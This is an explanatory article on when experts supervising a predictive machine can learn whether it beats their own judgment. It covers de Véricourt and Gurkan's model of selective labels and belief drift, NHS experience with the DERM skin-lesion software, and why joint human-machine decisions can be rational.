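# When experts supervise and overrule a predicting machine: joint decisions, and when to adopt or abandon the machine

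## An expert, a machine and what each case reveals

In supervised machine prediction, software (the machine) recommends whether to take a costly action in each case, and a trained person (the expert) makes the final decision. The machine may work from a photograph of a mole, a defendant's file or a shop's sales history. The expert judges the same case herself and may overrule the machine. Researchers ask when the two do better together than apart, and how the expert can find out whether the machine is better than she is. The answers affect whether an organisation should adopt or abandon the machine. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023), Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan, professors of management science at the business school ESMT Berlin, modelled these questions mathematically, using biopsy decisions as their example.

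*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) lists criminal justice, healthcare and financial services among the fields where organisations can now build AI into human decisions. In England, some hospitals use DERM, a program that assesses magnified photographs of moles and other skin lesions. NICE, which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on treatments and technology, allows DERM to be used for three years while more evidence is gathered, and left that recommendation unchanged at its review in March 2026. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) follows the first 1,230 lesions that one department in the North West of England assessed with DERM, starting in November 2024.

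### One mole, two opinions

Suppose a family doctor refers a man to hospital with a dark mole on his back. An assistant photographs the mole through a magnifying lens. The machine labels it a possible melanoma and recommends a biopsy. The dermatologist examines the mole and thinks it is a harmless growth.

If she orders the biopsy, a pathologist examines the tissue, and some days later she learns whether the machine was right. The mole is then a verified case. If she sends the man home, she will not learn whether the machine caught a cancer she overlooked or raised a false alarm, unless the mole changes and he comes back.

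In the reverse case, the machine calls the mole harmless and she is worried. If she trusts her own judgment, she orders the biopsy, and the result shows whether the machine was right. Her decisions therefore determine which of their disagreements are ever resolved.

### Counting right and wrong calls

The quality of her decision depends partly on how common cancer is among such patients. The base rate, p, is the share of cases in which acting is in fact right. NICE puts it at 6% for urgent skin cancer referrals in the UK, so 1,000 referrals contain about 60 cancers and 940 lesions that need no biopsy.

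Two further rates describe the expert and the machine. Sensitivity is the share of cases needing action that each flags. Specificity is the share of cases not needing action that each leaves alone. Suppose the expert has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and the machine has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%.

| | Expert flags | Expert leaves alone | Machine flags | Machine leaves alone | Total |
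|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 54 | 6 | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| No cancer | 188 | 752 | 282 | 658 | 940 |
| All cases | 242 | 758 | 339 | 661 | 1,000 |

These round numbers are illustrative but plausible. In the studies that NICE reviewed, DERM's sensitivity for cancer ranged from 94% to 100% and its specificity from 45% to 73%.

Because the base rate is low, most of the machine's alarms are false, even though it finds 57 of the 60 cancers. It flags 339 lesions, and only those 57, or 17%, are cancer. The many false alarms a dermatologist sees are therefore not in themselves evidence that the machine is bad.

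The table also doesn't show whether the expert or the machine is better. The machine finds three more cancers but leads to 94 more needless biopsies, so comparing them requires weighing a missed cancer against a needless biopsy.

### When acting is worth its cost

Let c be the cost of a needless biopsy (the scar, the worry, the pathologist's time) and B the benefit of a needed one, compared with leaving the cancer where it is. If the probability of cancer is q, a biopsy brings an expected benefit of q × B and an expected cost of (1 − q) × c. Acting is worthwhile when

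q × B ≥ (1 − q) × c, which is the same as q ≥ c / (B + c).

The fraction on the right is the action threshold, r. If the benefit of a needed biopsy is four times the harm of a needless one, r is 1/5, or 20%. We can also work out the ratio from a person's threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy at a cancer risk of 20% or more but not below, which means he treats a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. The expert in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model also acts when the probability reaches r, given her judgment and the machine's recommendation.

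The threshold depends on the treatment and the clinician as well as the disease. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* points out that a more effective treatment raises B and so lowers r. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* reports that clinicians differ in the risk threshold at which they will perform a biopsy. In a prostate cancer study, *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram integrating MRI findings*, raising the threshold by just five points, from 25% to 30%, spared a further 21 patients a biopsy but missed six more significant cancers.

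In the table, the machine finds three more cancers than the expert but leads to 94 more needless biopsies, about 31 for each extra cancer. If the choice is between always following the machine and always following the expert, the machine is better for anyone who considers one missed cancer worse than 31 needless biopsies, which means a threshold below about 3%. Above that threshold, the expert is better.

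The case of the man with the mole differs because the dermatologist has both opinions. If she and the machine make mistakes independently, then in about 231 of the 1,000 cases the machine flags a lesion that she would leave alone, and about six of those 231 are cancers. The probability of cancer in these cases is 2.5%. She should therefore order the biopsy, against her first judgment, if her threshold is 2%, but overrule the machine if it is 5%, even though the machine's sensitivity is higher than hers.

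### Who decides, and who decides about the machine

An organisation that can obtain such a machine has three arrangements open to it:

- the expert decides alone, without the machine;
- the expert supervises the machine and may overrule it;
- the machine decides alone.

All three options are available for DERM. A dermatologist can assess the photographs without it, a clinician can check its output, which the NHS calls a "second read", or DERM can work autonomously. In autonomous use, patients whose lesions DERM labels benign leave the urgent pathway without a clinician's review, while a dermatologist still sees those whose lesions it labels as cancer or pre-cancer. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises hospitals to consider starting with the second read and says they can move to autonomous use once there is local confidence in how DERM is working.

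A fair evaluation needs to compare the expert alone, the machine alone and the two together. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) built their statistical framework around that comparison in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*. The choice of baseline matters. In *AutoAnalysis*, a running meta-analysis, Vaccaro and Almaatouq (2026) find that human-AI combinations on average do better than humans alone but worse than whichever of the human or the AI performs better alone.

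An expert can also have formal authority over every decision while the machine in practice makes some of them alone. The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, model a person who has authority over many kinds of decision but whose judgment gets worse as she spreads her attention. She does best by watching only the decisions where her judgment is worth most. The machine has what they call real authority over the rest, although her input would have improved those decisions too.

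The dermatologist's decision about one mole is separate from the decision whether to keep the machine. For the mole, she compares one probability with one threshold. Whether to keep the machine depends on how it performs over thousands of cases, what it costs and what else is available, and somebody else often makes that decision, such as a hospital board or a national body. She can overrule the machine on one mole and still be right to want to keep it. Most of NICE's conditions for DERM concern the machine as a whole. They call for regular monitoring of its performance, and NICE may revise or withdraw its guidance if it does not receive the agreed evidence. At the end of the three years, NICE will assess whether DERM is fit for routine use. One condition applies to individual cases, requiring that a healthcare professional should review those of people with black or brown skin, for whom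 there is less evidence.

The two decisions are still connected, because a hospital judges the machine on a record of decisions about single cases. In de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, the expert mainly tries to make the best choice for the case at hand, because the stakes are high. For example, a dermatologist does not cut into a patient just to test the machine.

### Outcomes that stay hidden

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this difficulty its usual name in machine learning. A "label" is the true outcome of a case, and labels are selective when human decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. Verification bias is the error a supervising expert makes when she judges the machine only on verified cases, even though cases are verified only if she acted.

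Hiring works like the biopsy. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) notes that an employer sees how well a candidate does the job only after hiring that candidate. If a manager turns down an applicant whom the machine favours, the employer does not learn whether the machine was right.

In bail decisions the reverse is true, because the action, detention, hides the outcome. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained an algorithm on records of people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, so court records could test that ranking, and they showed that 56.3% of those released failed to appear. The records could not test the algorithm on defendants whom it would have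 released but judges had jailed. D’Amour found the same limitation while consulting on small loans. Repayment data could test the machine when it predicted default on a loan that an officer had approved, but not when it favoured an applicant whom the officer had refused.

The verified cases are not only fewer but also unrepresentative. If the expert in the table orders biopsies only for the 242 lesions she flags, 22% of the biopsied lesions are cancers, against 6% of all referrals. The six cancers she overlooked are missing from the biopsy record, so her sensitivity calculated from that record is 54 out of 54.

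In the notation of *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), the goal is to estimate P(Y=1 | X), the probability of the outcome Y given the recorded facts X. The records only give P(Y=1 | X, D=1), the probability given those facts and a human decision (D=1) that reveals the outcome. Comparing only patients with the same recorded facts does not remove the difference between the two, because doctors also respond to things nobody records, such as how much pain a patient is in and how sick the patient looks (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024, *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*). A doctor may test only one of two patients with identical records because of such an unrecorded difference.

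DERM's results show how large the effect might be. On lesions that were biopsied, Earnshaw and colleagues found a specificity of 21% for the machine and 61% for dermatologists. At two other NHS hospitals, Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2023), in *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, found that DERM's newer version had a specificity of 61% to 65% for telling cancer from everything else. They counted a lesion as harmless if a dermatologist had judged it so, with or without a biopsy. Selection lowers the specificity measured on biopsied lesions, because moles that look harmless to everybody seldom reach a pathologist, and the machine's correct decisions about them are not counted. It may not explain the whole gap, since the hospitals and patients differed, and perhaps the software did too. In the department that Earnshaw and colleagues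 studied, a dermatologist remotely reviewed 311 lesions that DERM had been able to diagnose, and discharged 231 of them at that stage.

NICE reports that only 27,747 of the 85,955 lesions in the manufacturer's NHS data had been through hospital assessment with a recent version of DERM and had final outcomes usable for calculating sensitivity. Its committee was also uneasy about a study that treated a single dermatologist's diagnosis as the truth for every lesion without a biopsy. For those lesions, the machine is marked wrong even if it correctly identifies a cancer the dermatologist missed. The wider literature has similar weaknesses. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) found AI and dermatologists comparable across 11 prospective studies, but with a high risk of bias in how the studies selected patients.

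Learning is much easier in demand forecasting. Suppose the machine forecasts sales of 80 crates next week and recommends reordering, but the shop manager expects to sell 50, already has 100 in the storeroom, and overrules it. By the end of the week the till has recorded what customers bought, so she can check the forecast even though she did not follow it. If she had held only 50 crates and sold them all, however, she would know that demand was at least 50 but not whether it would have reached 80. She would still have learned something, whereas the dermatologist learns nothing from the discharged patient.

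### Avoiding a good machine, following a wrong one

Algorithm aversion means avoiding a machine that is better than one's own judgment, and automation bias means following a machine when it is wrong. In the experiments of *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, for example, people show automation bias when they accept a system's mistaken assessment of a defendant's guilt.

Counting how often experts overrule the machine doesn't reveal either fault. According to NICE, when clinicians at two hospitals gave DERM's proposed discharges a second read, they reversed 40% to 50% of them. That figure could reflect aversion or sensible caution about cancer, and to tell which, we would need to know what the lesions actually were and decide how much a missed cancer matters. Experts can also persistently overrule a better machine for reasons other than distrust. ESMT Berlin's *Machines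 can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), the press release on de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, attributes some of this overruling to the expert's work setting, where she often gets no result to learn from when she decides not to act.

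## How the expert's belief about the machine moves

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* describes an expert who has no prejudice against machines and knows all the relevant probabilities. She may still never find out whether her machine is better than she is, because she does what is best for the case in front of her and learns about the machine only from verified cases.

### What the model assumes

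Cases arrive one at a time, and in each case acting is right with probability p, the base rate. The expert judges the case with sensitivity α_H and specificity β_H, and the machine makes a recommendation. The machine is one of two types, and its type never changes. The better type has sensitivity α_B and specificity β_B, and the worse type has sensitivity α_W and specificity β_W. The expert knows all these numbers but not which type of machine she has. Her belief, b, is the probability she assigns to the better type.

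The expert and the machine are assumed to make their mistakes independently. For instance, the machine is as likely to miss a cancer that she catches as one that she misses, and the same goes for false alarms on harmless lesions. This is a strong assumption, since the machine may well also flag a harmless mole that looks odd to a dermatologist.

For each case, the expert combines her own judgment and the machine's recommendation with p and b to get a single probability that acting is right, and compares it with her action threshold, r. She is what economists call myopic, because she gives no weight to what acting might teach her about the machine.

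If the expert acts, she sees the true state of the case and updates her belief b using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Otherwise, b stays the same.

An illustrative example shows how this works. Suppose the expert has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%, a better machine would have 90% on both, and a worse machine 70% on both. The base rate is 20%, and so is her action threshold. When she and the machine agree, she does what they both recommend, whatever she believes about the machine. When they disagree, the probability that acting is right depends on the machine's type:

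| | Machine is better | Machine is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Expert flags the case, machine does not | 10% | 30% |
| Machine flags the case, expert does not | 36% | 13% |

If she were certain the machine was better, she would follow it in both kinds of disagreement, because 36% is above her threshold and 10% is below it. If she were certain it was worse, she would follow her own judgment in both.

The model requires that her belief matter in this way, so it covers only some thresholds. In the example, her threshold r has to lie between about 13% and 30%. An expert with a threshold of 5% would act whenever she or the machine flagged a case, however good she thought the machine was, so the theorems below would not apply to her.

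When the threshold r is 20%, she switches from her own judgment to the machine's once b passes 50%. At 50%, the machine is equally likely to be 90% or 70% accurate, so on average it is as accurate as she is. At other thresholds, there is a middle range of b in which neither her judgment nor the machine's always determines the decision. If r is 25%, she acts only when both flag the case, as long as b is between 25% and 71%. If r is 15%, she acts when either flags it, as long as b is between 19% and 75%.

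### Belief as a random walk

De Véricourt and Gurkan follow the belief in the form of log odds,

L = log(b / (1 − b)),

using natural logarithms. L is 0 when b is 50%, about 2.2 when b is 90% and about −2.2 when b is 10%. As the expert approaches certainty that the machine is better, L grows without limit, and as she approaches certainty that it is worse, L falls without limit.

Log odds are useful because they turn Bayes' rule into addition. Each verified case adds a step to L, and the size of the step depends only on what the machine recommended and what turned out to be true.

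| Case | Step added to L | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Machine rightly flags it | log(α_B / α_W) | +0.25 |
| Machine raises a false alarm | log((1 − β_B) / (1 − β_W)) | −1.10 |
| Machine rightly leaves it alone | log(β_B / β_W) | +0.25 |
| Machine misses it | log((1 − α_B) / (1 − α_W)) | −1.10 |
| Not verified | none | 0 |

A mistake moves the expert's belief much more than a correct recommendation does, because both types of machine are usually right but the worse one makes three times as many mistakes. More than four correct recommendations are needed to make up for one mistake. If the expert starts at b = 50%, one correct flag raises her belief to 56%, while one false alarm lowers it to 25%.

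Since the cases are random, L takes a random walk. Its long-run direction depends on the average step per case, or drift. If the drift stays positive, the expert ends up certain that the machine is better, and if it stays negative, certain that it is worse. But the drift can change as her belief b changes, because b affects when she acts, and she verifies a case only by acting.

### If one party always decides

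To see where learning fails, de Véricourt and Gurkan begin with two simpler arrangements, in which the same party makes every decision.

Suppose first that the expert always follows her own judgment, but notes down what the machine recommended. Whenever she acts, she can check the machine's recommendation against the result. The drift is then

p α_H [α log(α_B / α_W) + (1 − α) log((1 − α_B) / (1 − α_W))]
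+ (1 − p)(1 − β_H) [β log(β_B / β_W) + (1 − β) log((1 − β_B) / (1 − β_W))],

where α and β are the sensitivity and specificity that the machine really has. If the machine is better, each bracket is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another, which is always positive when they differ. If the machine is worse, both brackets are negative. The drift therefore points towards the truth at every base rate, and Theorem 1 states that her belief converges to it.

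Her verified cases still include too many cancers. At a base rate of 20%, she acts on 32% of cases, and half of those need action. This does not matter, because Bayes' rule compares how each type of machine would have done on cases whose true state she now knows. It also does not matter which cancers she sees, as long as the machine's mistakes are independent of hers. On average, L rises by 0.037 per case if the machine is better and falls by 0.049 if it is worse.

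Now suppose instead that she always follows the machine. She acts only when it flags a case, so she verifies its correct flags and its false alarms. She never verifies a case that it leaves alone, whether rightly or wrongly. Only two terms remain in the drift:

p α log(α_B / α_W) + (1 − p)(1 − β) log((1 − β_B) / (1 − β_W)).

If the better machine has both higher sensitivity and higher specificity, as in the example, the first term is positive and the second is negative. Which is larger in magnitude depends on the base rate. When few cases need action, even a good machine has many more chances to raise a false alarm than to flag a case correctly.

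Setting the drift to zero gives the base rate at which its sign changes. Let k = log(α_B / α_W) and m = log((1 − β_W) / (1 − β_B)), which are 0.25 and 1.10 in the example. For a better machine the limit is

p_B = (1 − β_B) m / [α_B k + (1 − β_B) m],

and for a worse machine it is

p_W = (1 − β_W) m / [α_W k + (1 − β_W) m].

In the example, p_B is about 0.33 and p_W is about 0.65. p_W, the limit for the worse machine, is always higher because a worse machine raises more false alarms for each correct flag.

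By Theorem 2, if the machine is better but the base rate is below p_B, an expert who always follows it becomes certain that it is worse. If the machine is worse but the base rate is above p_W, she becomes certain that it is better. She learns the truth in both cases only if the base rate lies between p_B and p_W.

The next table counts 100 average cases for each kind of error. Each total is the sum of the steps those cases add to L, or would add if she could verify them.

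| | Better machine, base rate 20% | | Worse machine, base rate 70% | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Cases | Effect on L | Cases | Effect on L |
| Correct flags | 18 | +4.5 | 49 | +12.3 |
| False alarms | 8 | −8.8 | 9 | −9.9 |
| **Total she sees** | 26 | −4.3 | 58 | +2.4 |
| Rightly left alone | 72 | +18.1 | 21 | +5.3 |
| Missed | 2 | −2.2 | 21 | −23.1 |
| **Total she does not see** | 74 | +15.9 | 42 | −17.8 |

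In 100 cases, the better machine makes 10 mistakes, and the expert sees 8 of them, along with 18 of its 90 correct recommendations. The worse machine makes 30 mistakes, but she sees only 9 of them.

### When she can overrule

An expert who supervises the machine moves between these two arrangements as b changes. At low b she follows her own judgment, so she verifies the cases she flags, while at high b she follows the machine, so she verifies the cases it flags. If her threshold leaves a middle range, then in that range she verifies either only the cases they both flag or every case at least one of them flags.

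What finally happens to her belief does not depend on that middle range. The walk can cross it many times, but it cannot stay there for ever. De Véricourt and Gurkan therefore need only the direction of the drift at low and at high belief. They obtain one theorem for each type of machine:

- **The machine is better (Theorem 3).** If p is at or below p_B, her belief never settles. It keeps returning to the middle, and she keeps changing between following the machine and overruling it. If p is above p_B, she becomes certain that the machine is better.
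- **The machine is worse (Theorem 4).** If p is at or below p_W, she becomes certain that it is worse. If p is above p_W, she becomes certain of one answer or the other, and chance determines which.

The following table gives the drift in the example at three base rates. In each case, r equals p, which keeps the switching point at b = 50%.

| Base rate | Machine | Drift when b is below 50% | Drift when b is above 50% | Result |
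|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Better | +0.037 | −0.043 | She hesitates for ever |
| 20% | Worse | −0.049 | −0.228 | She rejects it |
| 50% | Better | +0.058 | +0.058 | She recognises it |
| 50% | Worse | −0.077 | −0.077 | She rejects it |
| 70% | Better | +0.072 | +0.125 | She recognises it |
| 70% | Worse | −0.095 | +0.024 | She may reject it or accept it |

With the better machine and a base rate of 20%, the expert's belief in the machine moves back towards the middle whenever it gets high or low. While she doubts the machine, she decides for herself, and the cases she verifies raise her belief. Once it passes 50%, she begins to follow the machine. She then sees its false alarms but not the many harmless cases it correctly leaves alone, so her belief falls again.

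Because L has no long-run trend, the two drifts must balance, so she follows the machine about 47% of the time and her own judgment about 53% of the time. She overrules the machine in roughly 14% of all cases, and this rate does not fall with experience. Her decisions have a sensitivity and a specificity of about 85%, which is better than the 80% she would reach alone but below the 90% she would reach by always following the machine.

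Many screening decisions have base rates this low. NICE gives a base rate of 6% for urgent skin cancer referrals, far below the example's p_B of 33%. With the example's error rates, a dermatologist whose threshold is between roughly 4% and 10% would meet the conditions for hesitating for ever over a better machine.

At a base rate of 50%, the problem disappears, because enough of the machine's flags are correct for her belief to drift the right way at both ends. She also learns fairly quickly. If the machine is better, her belief climbs from 50% to 95% in a little over 50 cases on average.

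At 70%, the danger is that the expert comes to trust the worse machine. While she doubts it, the cases she verifies expose some of its misses, and her doubts grow. But if a lucky run raises her belief in it above 50%, she starts following it and stops seeing its misses. Most of the cases it flags do need action, because most cases do, so its record looks good. A standard bound for random walks shows that once her belief reaches 90%, it has at least an even chance of never dropping below 50% again. A lender whose applicants mostly repay could be in a similar position, since most of the loans a mediocre machine recommends would turn out well.

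An expert who can overrule the machine is thus more likely to judge it correctly than one who always follows it, though she may still be wrong. At 20%, an expert who always followed the better machine would become certain that it was worse. If she can overrule it, she returns to her own judgment before that happens and collects evidence in the machine's favour. At 70%, an expert who always followed the worse machine would always end up accepting it, while one who can overrule it has some chance of discovering that it is worse.

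### An older problem in economics

Economists have known since the 1970s that a rational decision-maker may fail to learn. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) compared a shop that doesn't know how customers respond to its prices with a gambler choosing between slot machines, and showed that even a shop following the best possible policy may never discover the truth. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) studies a seller who knows that one of two demand curves is correct and always sets the price that is best for the next customer. In one example, the curves cross at a price of 1, where a sale is equally likely under both, so she learns nothing by charging it. She chooses this price when she gives one of the curves a probability of 67%. If that curve is the true one and she starts at 50%, her belief is certain to approach 67% and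 get stuck there. *Some People Never Learn, Rationally* (Loertscher and McLennan, 2012) shows that this can happen even to someone who cares about the future and values experiments. In these models the belief always settles, because a person who uses all her evidence correctly cannot expect her belief to move in either direction. The supervising expert leaves out some of her evidence, so her belief may never settle.

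### What unverified cases could teach her

The main objection to the model is that a careful expert would learn from how often the machine agrees with her. Even when the dermatologist sends a patient home, she knows what the machine recommended and what she thought herself. In the example, a better machine agrees with her in 74% of cases and a worse machine in 62%, whatever the base rate. Given enough cases, she could tell the two types apart by counting agreements, without any biopsies.

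De Véricourt and Gurkan agree, and their Proposition 1 proves that a fully Bayesian expert always learns which type of machine she has, whatever the base rate. For each unverified case, she compares how likely her opinion and the machine's would be together with a better machine and with a worse one, and adds the logarithm of the ratio to L. At a base rate of 20%, for example, she and a better machine would both leave a case alone 58% of the time, against 46% with a worse machine, so each time this happens L rises by log(0.58 / 0.46), or 0.23.

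In the example, when she follows a better machine at a base rate of 20%, the verified cases lower L by 0.043 per case on average, but the unverified ones raise it by 0.134. Her belief no longer falls back, so she recognises that the machine is better.

The expert can also give these cases partial weight. In Theorem 8, she multiplies the step from each unverified case by a number ε between 0 and 1. At ε = 0 she behaves as in the original model, and at ε = 1 she is fully Bayesian. If the machine is better and the base rate is below p_B, she hesitates for ever when ε is at or below a threshold ε_B and learns the truth when ε is above it. If the machine is worse and the base rate is above p_W, she risks accepting it only when ε is below another threshold, ε_W.

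In the example, ε_B is 0.043 / 0.134, or about 0.32, at a base rate of 20%, and about 0.45 at a base rate of 6%. For the worse machine, ε_W is about 0.21 at a base rate of 70%. (The appendix prints the formula for ε_W with some of the better machine's rates in the denominator, apparently by mistake. The worse machine's rates give 0.21.) An expert who gives an unverified case half the weight it deserves would therefore escape the trap at all three base rates.

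### Which expert is more realistic?

Few people are likely to come close to the fully Bayesian expert by intuition alone. A pathologist's report that the machine was wrong is a definite event, but a harmless-looking mole that everyone agreed on is easy to forget. De Véricourt and Gurkan cite research on selective attention and on how striking events distort what physicians learn about drug quality. In ESMT Berlin's account of the research, experts don't change their trust in the machine when they don't observe the result. This corresponds to ε = 0, the extreme at which the model's failures are most severe.

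Algorithms, like people, can leave out unverified cases. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) examines the shortcut of training an algorithm only on the people it has accepted. In one of its examples, the algorithm's measured error then keeps falling as its setting moves to the far end of the permitted range, so tuning it on the data it collects would lead to an extreme policy.

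To judge how much an agreement should change her belief about the machine, the fully Bayesian expert also has to know the base rate and her own sensitivity and specificity. A dermatologist cannot get these from her biopsy record, which leaves out the cancers she overlooked. She would need an outside study, or long follow-up of the patients she sent home.

A hospital is better placed than a single dermatologist because its computers can store every recommendation and first opinion, and count how often they agree over thousands of cases. The original assumption therefore seems realistic for an expert who learns from day-to-day experience, but too pessimistic for an organisation that keeps complete records and has reliable estimates of the rates involved.

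Those estimates would still not be enough if the model behind them were wrong. Economists use the term misspecified learning for cases where a person reasons correctly within a mistaken picture of the world. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) reviews the theory, including situations in which a person's actions determine what data she gets. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) note that earlier research found economically natural conditions under which beliefs in such situations never converge.

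The most doubtful assumption here is that the machine's mistakes are independent of the expert's. At a base rate of 20%, the better machine could still be 90% accurate overall but go wrong only on cases that the expert also gets wrong. In 100 cases, she flags 16 that need action and 16 that do not. The machine is right about all of the first 16 but raises a false alarm on 8 of the other 16. If she decides alone and checks the machine against these 32 verified cases, she counts 24 correct recommendations and 8 mistakes. With independent mistakes, she would have counted about 29 and 3.

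The extra mistakes reverse the drift at low belief, from +0.037 to −0.028. At high belief it remains −0.043. An expert who ignores unverified cases now becomes certain that the better machine is worse, instead of hesitating over it. Partial overlap can be enough for this to happen, since the drift at low belief reaches zero when the machine wrongly flags about a third of the harmless cases that she wrongly flags and misses about 4% of the cancers that she catches.

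DERM's results suggest that, in practice, the same cases are often hard for both the expert and the machine. If dermatologists chose biopsies by their own judgment alone, and their mistakes were independent of DERM's, its specificity would be the same on biopsied harmless lesions as on all harmless lesions. The NHS studies found it much lower on the biopsied ones. Differences between the hospitals, and any influence DERM had on who received a biopsy, may explain part of the gap.

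If the expert counted agreements in this example, her belief in the better machine would drift upward by about 0.11 at both low and high belief, even if she wrongly assumed that mistakes were independent. But shared mistakes make any machine look good by that measure. Suppose that, at a base rate of 70%, a worse machine repeats every mistake the expert makes and adds some of its own. It agrees with her in 90% of cases, more than she would expect even from a better machine. The drift is then about +0.01 at both low and high belief, and the fully Bayesian expert of Proposition 1 becomes certain that the worse machine is better.

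## Why it can be rational to decide jointly

An expert who is unsure whether the machine is better than she is may do best by using both opinions, even though she would follow only one if she knew which was better. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* offers this as a new explanation for complementarity. The older explanations hold even when she knows exactly how good the machine is. But people can also combine two opinions so badly that they would do better using only one.

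### Using both opinions while in doubt

In the earlier example, the expert is right in 80% of cases, the machine is right in either 90% or 70%, and the base rate is 20%. If the expert believes the two machine accuracies are equally likely, the machine's expected accuracy is also 80%, so their opinions cancel out when they disagree. The probability that acting is right is then 20%, as it was before either looked at the case. It is 80% when both flag the case and under 2% when neither does.

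She should therefore act in a disagreement if the downside of acting is small and her threshold, r, is 15%, but not if the downside is large and r is 28%.

At other beliefs the two kinds of disagreement no longer look alike. Let α(b) = bα_B + (1 − b)α_W be the machine's average sensitivity at belief b, and β(b) its average specificity. The odds that acting is right are

p / (1 − p) × α_H / (1 − β_H) × (1 − α(b)) / β(b) when only the expert flags the case, and

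p / (1 − p) × (1 − α_H) / β_H × α(b) / (1 − β(b)) when only the machine does.

As b rises, the first probability falls, reaching r at a belief De Véricourt and Gurkan call b⁻, and the second rises, reaching r at b⁺. She no longer acts on her own flag alone once b exceeds b⁻, and she acts on the machine's flag alone once b exceeds b⁺.

| Action threshold | b⁻ | b⁺ | Between the two beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
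| 15% | 75% | 19% | She acts if either flags the case |
| 20% | 50% | 50% | There is no middle range |
| 28% | 10% | 81% | She acts only if both flag it |

To show what the middle range is worth, the table gives the average value per case. A needed action counts as 1, a needless one as −r / (1 − r), which is −0.176 when r is 15%, and leaving a case alone as 0.

| Rule | Belief is 50% | She knows the machine is better | She knows the machine is worse |
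|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 0.132 | **0.132** | **0.132** |
| Machine alone | 0.132 | **0.166** | 0.098 |
| Act if either flags | **0.141** | 0.156 | 0.126 |
| Act only if both flag | 0.122 | 0.141 | 0.104 |

At a belief of 50%, the best rule is to act if either the expert or the machine flags a case. In 1,000 cases, this rule leads to 192 of the 200 needed actions and 288 needless ones, while the expert alone takes 160 of each. The 32 extra needed actions outweigh the 128 extra needless ones by about nine points.

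If she knew which machine she had, she would drop the joint rule, because the better machine does best alone and the worse one only adds noise to her judgment. The joint rule is never the best choice for either type of machine, but it is never far behind, so it protects her when she doesn't know which one she has. If she were told before she began, she could expect 0.149 per case instead of 0.132, and the joint rule achieves more than half of that improvement.

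The same happens when acting is expensive. With r at 28%, if she thinks there is a 50% chance that the machine is better, requiring both flags yields 0.116, compared with 0.098 for relying on either party alone. Once she knows the machine is better, relying on it alone yields 0.149, compared with 0.138 for requiring both flags.

An expert has this reason to decide jointly only while she doubts the machine. But at a base rate of 20%, an expert who learns only from verified cases never stops doubting the better machine, so she could keep using the joint rule forever, and each time it would be rational given what she believes.

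An outside evaluator who knew that the machine was better, however, would score the pair at 0.156 and the machine at 0.166, and conclude that the expert was lowering the score. Doubt therefore explains why a sensible expert keeps overruling a better machine, but not how the two together could actually outperform the better of them.

### Mistakes that differ

For a joint decision to be rational, the expert has to contribute something the machine lacks. In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) trace such contributions to differences in the information that the expert and the machine have, or in how they process the same information. Either difference can lead them to make different mistakes.

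Suppose 200 of 1,000 cases need action, and the expert knows that her machine is better than she is, with 90% sensitivity and specificity against her 80%. The machine alone would find 180 of the 200. Acting on the cases that only she flags would add 16 needed actions and 144 needless ones, so each of those cases has a 10% chance of needing action. If her threshold is 5%, she should act on them, because that threshold means accepting up to 19 needless actions for each needed one. She therefore improves the result even though she is worse than the machine on both measures.

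With these two parties, deciding jointly is best if the threshold is below 10%, where either flag is enough, or above 36%, where she should require both. Between those values, fully adopting the machine is best.

The benefit is largest when neither party's opinion is strong enough on its own to justify acting. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The doctor and the machine each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. After one flag the probability of disease is only 6.5%, but after two independent flags it is 83.1%. If treatment is worthwhile only above 50%, a flag from just one of them could not justify it, but treating the patients whom both flag would reach about half of the sick.

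If an expert who is right 80% of the time and a machine that is right 90% of the time make independent mistakes, both are wrong in only 2% of cases. Someone who always knew which of them to follow would be right 98% of the time. Fixed rules such as "act if either flags a case" achieve only part of that improvement, because they settle every disagreement of the same kind in the same way.

### What only the expert can see

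Private information lets the expert tell disagreements apart. A radiologist can talk to the patient, for instance, while the machine sees only the scan.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, use a simple example. Each case has two numbers, H and M, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The expert sees only H and the machine sees only M. The choice is between a safe option, such as detaining a defendant, and a risky option, such as release, which turns out badly exactly when H + M is at least 1.

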